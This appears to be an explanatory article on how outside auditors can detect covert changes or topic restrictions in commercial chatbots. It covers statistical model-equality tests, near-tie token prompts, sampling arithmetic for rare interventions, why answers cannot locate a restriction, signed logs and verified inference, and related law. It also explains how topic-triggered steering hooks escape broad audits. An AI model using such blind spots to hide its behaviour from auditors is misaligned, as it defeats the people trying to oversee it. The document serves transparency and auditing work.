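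The Board's report includes no replies from the companies. Several AI companies did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked about the study, according to Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board has no formal way to influence any of the companies except Meta.

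### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

An auditor can test whether a service's answers have changed in any way, instead of looking for refusals. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that compares answers from two sources, such as the open weights of a Llama model and a company that claims to run it. For a closed model, the auditor can compare today's answers with last month's.

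The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they contain the same token. If S is the average similarity, A is the first set of answers and B is the second, the distance between them is

distance = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 · S(A, B)

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 30% of positions on average, while answers from different sources match at 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether 0.10 could be due to chance, the auditor can mix the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random divisions give a distance of 0.10 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

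With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial Llama services in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original weights. The test doesn't show whether such a difference is harmful, since a company may have compressed the model to save money.

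More recent methods need less data. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. A model gives each token a score, z, and chooses it with a probability proportional to

exp(z / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If two tokens both score 5.00, the model picks each equally often. Suppose a small change to the model raises one score to 5.01. At a temperature of 1, that token becomes only 1% more likely than the other, which would be very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times more likely, so the other token practically disappears.

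Auditors can find these prompts without access to the model. They send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. Later they resend these inputs and check whether the mix of answers has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 services and found suitable prompts for most of them. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also rely only on the model's answers.

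Some services also report the probability of each token, which makes small changes easier to see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months. Two of the providers asked about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Why these tests can miss a restricted topic

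A test of this kind can only detect changes that affect the model's responses to the prompts it uses. This is less limiting for changes to the weights, because training on one subject can slightly alter a model's answers on others. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

Run-time steering with a switch, by contrast, affects only prompts that turn the switch on. An auditor could send a million prompts about cooking and football and miss a hook that responds only to questions about Port Ansel. To detect the hook, the auditor has to include prompts that trigger it, which requires some idea of the topic.

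Large faults can also go unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues recount that technical problems at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. That is more than 500 times the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected its silent safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to affect.

### The arithmetic of a rare intervention

If an intervention affects 0.03% of requests, the chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one is

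1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

A sample of 1,000 requests has about a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. An auditor would need about 10,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%, and even then the sample would contain only three affected requests on average. Sampling only programming requests might not help much, because an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the restrictions left most coding and machine-learning work unaffected.

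An auditor may also fail to recognise an affected request that is in the sample. Suppose that a model normally succeeds at 80% of tasks and the intervention lowers this to 70% on affected requests. The success rate across all traffic would fall only to 79.997%. Detecting this difference from success rates alone would take about 2.8 billion requests in each of two groups.

An auditor who already suspects a topic needs far fewer. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks required in each group is roughly

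n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70% takes 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 tasks per group. If the provider's classifier recognised only half of the auditor's tasks, the success rate would fall only to 75%, and the auditor would need about 1,090 per group.

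These numbers depend on a comparison group that the intervention doesn't affect, which may be hard to find. Fable 5 launched with the safeguards, so outsiders had no earlier results to compare. They could have used tasks from another area of programming, but those might have been easier to begin with.

One solution is to also give both sets of tasks to a second model. If the second model does equally well on both sets while the suspect does 10 points worse on one, difficulty is a less likely explanation for the gap. This comparison requires about 540 tasks in each of the four groups. The second model might still have different strengths, so the result would be evidence of suppression, not proof.

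### Why answers can't show where a restriction sits

Even if an auditor proves that a chatbot treats a topic differently, they can't tell from the answers alone which part of the system is responsible. Camargo (2026) gives a simple mathematical argument for this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*.

Suppose that a model blames the governor for the deaths at Port Ansel in 80% of its answers and the strikers in 20%. The provider wants these figures to be 10% and 90%. It can leave the weights alone and add software that multiplies the first probability by 0.125 and the second by 4.5:

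0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10

0.20 × 4.5 = 0.90

Another provider could train its model to produce 10% and 90% directly. Users of the two services would see the same mixture of answers and couldn't tell the services apart by asking more questions. In general, the software can produce any set of probabilities this way, as long as the original model has some chance of giving each answer the provider wants. Camargo argues that hidden instructions and steering vectors can create the same ambiguity.

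The argument applies only when an auditor can see only the model's answers. Other information can help, such as response times, token probabilities or a copy of the weights. For example, Spörer's comparison of two ways of accessing Kimi K2.6 suggested there was a filter on Moonshot's own service. Real providers may also imitate each other's behaviour less closely than the argument assumes. Camargo does not claim that any major company secretly steers its model's political or commercial answers in this way.

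So even if AI Watchman reliably detected a rise in refusals about abortion, that wouldn't show whether OpenAI had retrained the model, changed a hidden instruction or adjusted some other software. The Oversight Board's researchers turned off the cloud services' optional filters, so those filters are unlikely to have caused the refusals they found, but several other causes are still possible.

### Logs, auditor access and verified inference

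Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving auditors more information. Camargo proposes, among other measures, a signed log of every change to the rules that operate while a model runs, stored so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. An auditor could then check whether OpenAI changed anything relevant before the abortion refusals began. But the log would include only what the company records. If new training data accidentally caused the refusals, the log might list only a routine model update, with no mention of abortion.

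Direct access would help more, because an auditor inside the company could run the same requests with an intervention on and off, which provides the comparison group that outsiders lack. The company could also supply the requests its classifier had flagged, so the auditor would not have to search 10,000 requests to find the three affected. The auditor could then judge how much worse the answers were and how many harmless requests the classifier had caught. The company would need to protect its users' privacy, and the auditor would need a way to confirm that the tested system was the one the public uses.

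Verified inference addresses that last problem. In the version Camargo describes, the model runs in a protected part of the computer that can produce a signed statement containing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the weights, the run-time rules and the rest of the software. Changing any of these components would change its hash, so an auditor who had examined one version could check whether the company was still running it.

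Another approach is to recompute individual answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts statistical tests like Gao and colleagues' with checks that use a shared sampling seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Someone with the same weights, settings and seed can regenerate the answer and look for mismatched tokens. This could expose a single altered answer, although the check has to allow for small differences between computers. For a closed model, only an auditor with access to the weights could run this check.

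Neither kind of verification shows that a system is fair. If a company trained its model to blame the strikers, the hashes would correctly confirm that users were getting that model. Verification also has to cover the filters and hidden instructions, or a company could change the parts that nobody checks. It is most useful when combined with auditor access, because someone has to judge whether the verified rules are acceptable.

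### What the law requires

Existing law deals with covert suppression only indirectly. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour and meet its conditions on harm. Camargo points out that a slight bias in each answer might not meet those conditions, even if it affected millions of people. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose some information about how they recommend content. Camargo treats it as a model for future chatbot rules, but does not claim that it already requires companies to disclose every run-time intervention.

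The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, advises disclosing commercial relationships that might affect a recommendation. This could matter if a company paid to keep a chatbot from mentioning the company's competitors. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert notes that all but one of the statement's examples are hypothetical. As described, the proposal concerns hidden aims, so it might not cover refusals that nobody intended.

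The Oversight Board relies on the United Nations' nonbinding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say that companies should respect human rights. It wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government demands, and to tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer and which country it comes from. To give such notices reliably, a company would have to test its own models for the kind of pattern the Board found, including restrictions it never meant to create.
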